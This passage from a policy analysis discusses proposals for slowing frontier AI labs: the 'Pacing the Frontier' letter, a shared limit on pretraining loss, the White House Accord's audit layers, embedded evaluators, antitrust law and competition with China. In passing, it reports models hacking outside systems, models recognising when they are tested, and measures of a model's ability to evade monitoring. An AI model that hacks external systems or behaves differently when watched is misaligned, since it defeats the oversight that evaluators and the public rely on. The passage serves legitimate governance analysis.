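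Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what a six-week delay might cost. With his baseline numbers, each month of delay reduces a lab's odds against a rival by about 7%. A lab that finishes six weeks after two evenly matched rivals has a 31% chance of winning the commercial prize, instead of 33%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the delay would cost the lab about $25 billion on average. That is a serious loss, but not the certain defeat that people often predict for a lab that slows alone. Anthropic's actual cost may be smaller, because delaying pretraining by six weeks need not delay the finished model by as much.

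In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that deceiving the public like this would be so serious that somebody inside the company would probably expose it. Anthropic could answer the question by letting an independent evaluator compare its training schedule from before the decision with its records of chip use afterwards.

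### The Pacing the Frontier letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, employees of several frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

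The signers wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A government might prepare for a pause by learning to measure what models can do, inspecting how labs use their chips, and deciding who would have the authority to order a slowdown.

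The letter began with 1,224 signers and had more than 1,300 a week later, when Gottheimer (2026), a congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it in *STATEMENT*. An early count included 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff, judging by LinkedIn. Senior signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found only xAI conspicuously missing.

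Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter too mild. He said officials would immediately close a bridge if experts put its chance of collapse at even the lower of their estimates for AI destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that the situation was worse than the letter suggested, but argued that its vague wording had let people with very different fears sign it.

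That vagueness helped collect signatures, but the signers set no date for having the tools ready and named no event that would justify using them. A company can therefore support preparations for a slowdown for years without ever accepting one.

### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Researchers give the model a passage it has not seen and check how much probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Then

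loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. One that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| OpenAI's models | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
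|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| Models that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training data. Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large gains in ability.

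Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), wants labs to promise not to cross a first limit until their ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a specific milestone. One example would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The wait would last until labs reached the milestone, rather than for a set number of weeks.

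Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections. The most important is that pretraining loss does not measure progress from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan also compared GPT-4.5 with o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could stop the weaker model first.

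Kaplan also warned that labs could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its average loss would be much worse because it would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z.

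His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes a related problem, which is that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

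Labs' losses per token are also hard to compare because their software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one lab's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would correct this. The labs would also need to test on the same text, which an independent body could keep secret.

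Pachocki had already listed several of these problems, including comparisons between labs and progress outside pretraining, and had proposed "other measurements" alongside loss. Kaplan's additions therefore improve the plan more than they refute it. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a simple version of the limit would be good, though weaker than other ways to slow development. This version has a practical advantage over a broader test because a lab can forecast loss before a large training run and could therefore stop before building a model that crosses the limit.

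### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
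- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord could help with the weaknesses of OpenAI's earlier boards, because directors would hear from auditors as well as managers and the checks would begin during training. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An independent committee might have heard those warnings.

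But the Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and companies need not publish what the auditors find. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start".

The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue, and in his model better safety work can speed it up. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But the labs would respond by raising the share of their compute used for research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change this.

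Gan's conclusion is probably right for a lab whose audits go well, but it may be too strong for one whose audits go badly, because his model leaves out the oversight process. An audit would slow a lab if the auditor found a serious fault and the board committee refused to let training continue until staff had fixed it. The Accord calls on companies to fix such problems, but it does not require them to stop work in the meantime. If it did, audits would slow the labs that most need a limit on speed.

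### Checking that a lab has slowed down

The sponsors of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the labs to go beyond parallel promises and negotiate a common framework for slowing down, which third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said the framework should not replace government action, but they expected that action to be too slow.

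Anthropic's contribution to verification is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access to the lab, much like an employee's, who can examine training as it happens. Amodei compares the role to that of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to the arrangement on its own in September and has since begun working with evaluators.

Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint fails when a firm can hide its progress for too long. An evaluator that sees a new training run in its first week helps with this problem by giving rivals less reason to fear a secret lead. But the evaluator must be free to report what it sees. If the lab can end the contract or approve every public statement, rivals will have little reason to trust the reports.

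Alignment is much harder to verify than a training schedule. Pausing until a model is safe requires someone to know when it is safe, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes this harder to judge. Freedman told Axios that the strength of the labs' efforts would depend on both market pressure and "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". A pause of fixed length is easier to check but may end before the problem is solved.

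### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain level could look like a cartel's agreement to produce less. Felstead lists limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information as possible concerns. Even comparing loss figures could raise questions, since labs normally keep them secret.

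A safety motive may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A court might treat labs differently if they agreed on a technical safety standard and kept competing on everything else. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the effects of qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case rather than condemning them automatically.

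Uncertainty about the law can by itself discourage cooperation, because no company wants to be the test case. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Congress could create a specific exemption, perhaps one that covers safety limits but not prices. A government could also set the limit itself, and labs that followed it would not need an agreement with each other. Amodei accepts that some coordination will need government support.

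Labs could meanwhile adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. This carries less legal risk than a contract, though a court can sometimes infer an agreement from what companies say and do. But it brings back the original problem, because each lab can abandon its limit when it suspects that another has.

### What a slowdown would cost against China

An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones, which is Bessent's main argument against pausing. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of an American lead of 6 to 12 months. Four such delays would nearly exhaust a six-month lead, if each delayed the finished models by the full six weeks and Chinese labs never slowed.

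A short pause is therefore feasible, but repeated pauses or a long one would need China's cooperation or some way to slow its labs. Amodei proposes both, through safety talks and continued limits on chip exports. In his November essay, he welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

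Verification would be harder between countries than between companies. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. China and the United States would both have to admit inspectors or accept monitoring equipment. This would not require full trust, but each country would need to be able to detect cheating before it gave the other a decisive lead.

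### When slowing down is dangerous or self-serving

Slowing down can increase the danger because existing models stay in use during a pause and can cause harm every month. Suppose they carry a 0.5% monthly risk of catastrophe, and building the next model carries a 20% risk. If safety research reduces that 20% by 8% of its value each month, about the rate in Gan's baseline, a month's wait removes 1.6 percentage points of risk from the next model and adds 0.5 points from existing ones. If the research reduces it by only 1% of its value, the wait removes 0.2 points and still adds 0.5. A slowdown therefore makes people safer only if researchers use the time well. Amodei gives this as his reason for opposing a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and for favouring a slower pace now.

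A pause can also make the race faster afterwards. If chip supplies keep doubling every six months, labs will have four times as much compute after a year's pause. In Gan's model, that doubles the speed of research at any given level of capability. To keep the time they had gained, labs would need to return to full speed gradually or buy fewer chips during the pause. The delay would also harm patients waiting for treatments that AI might help discover.

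Other critics say that the labs talk about danger to advertise how powerful their models are, or that leading companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out. O'Callahan, who signed the letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because taking the warning at face value would be disturbing.

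The signers can sincerely support a limit and still benefit from it. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined earnings once they account for the risk of losing everything, so a selfish lab could want it too. The design of a limit is better evidence of motive than anything its supporters say. Slowing every lab by the same percentage would keep the leader in front, while a fixed ceiling like Pachocki's would make the leader stop first and let the others catch up.
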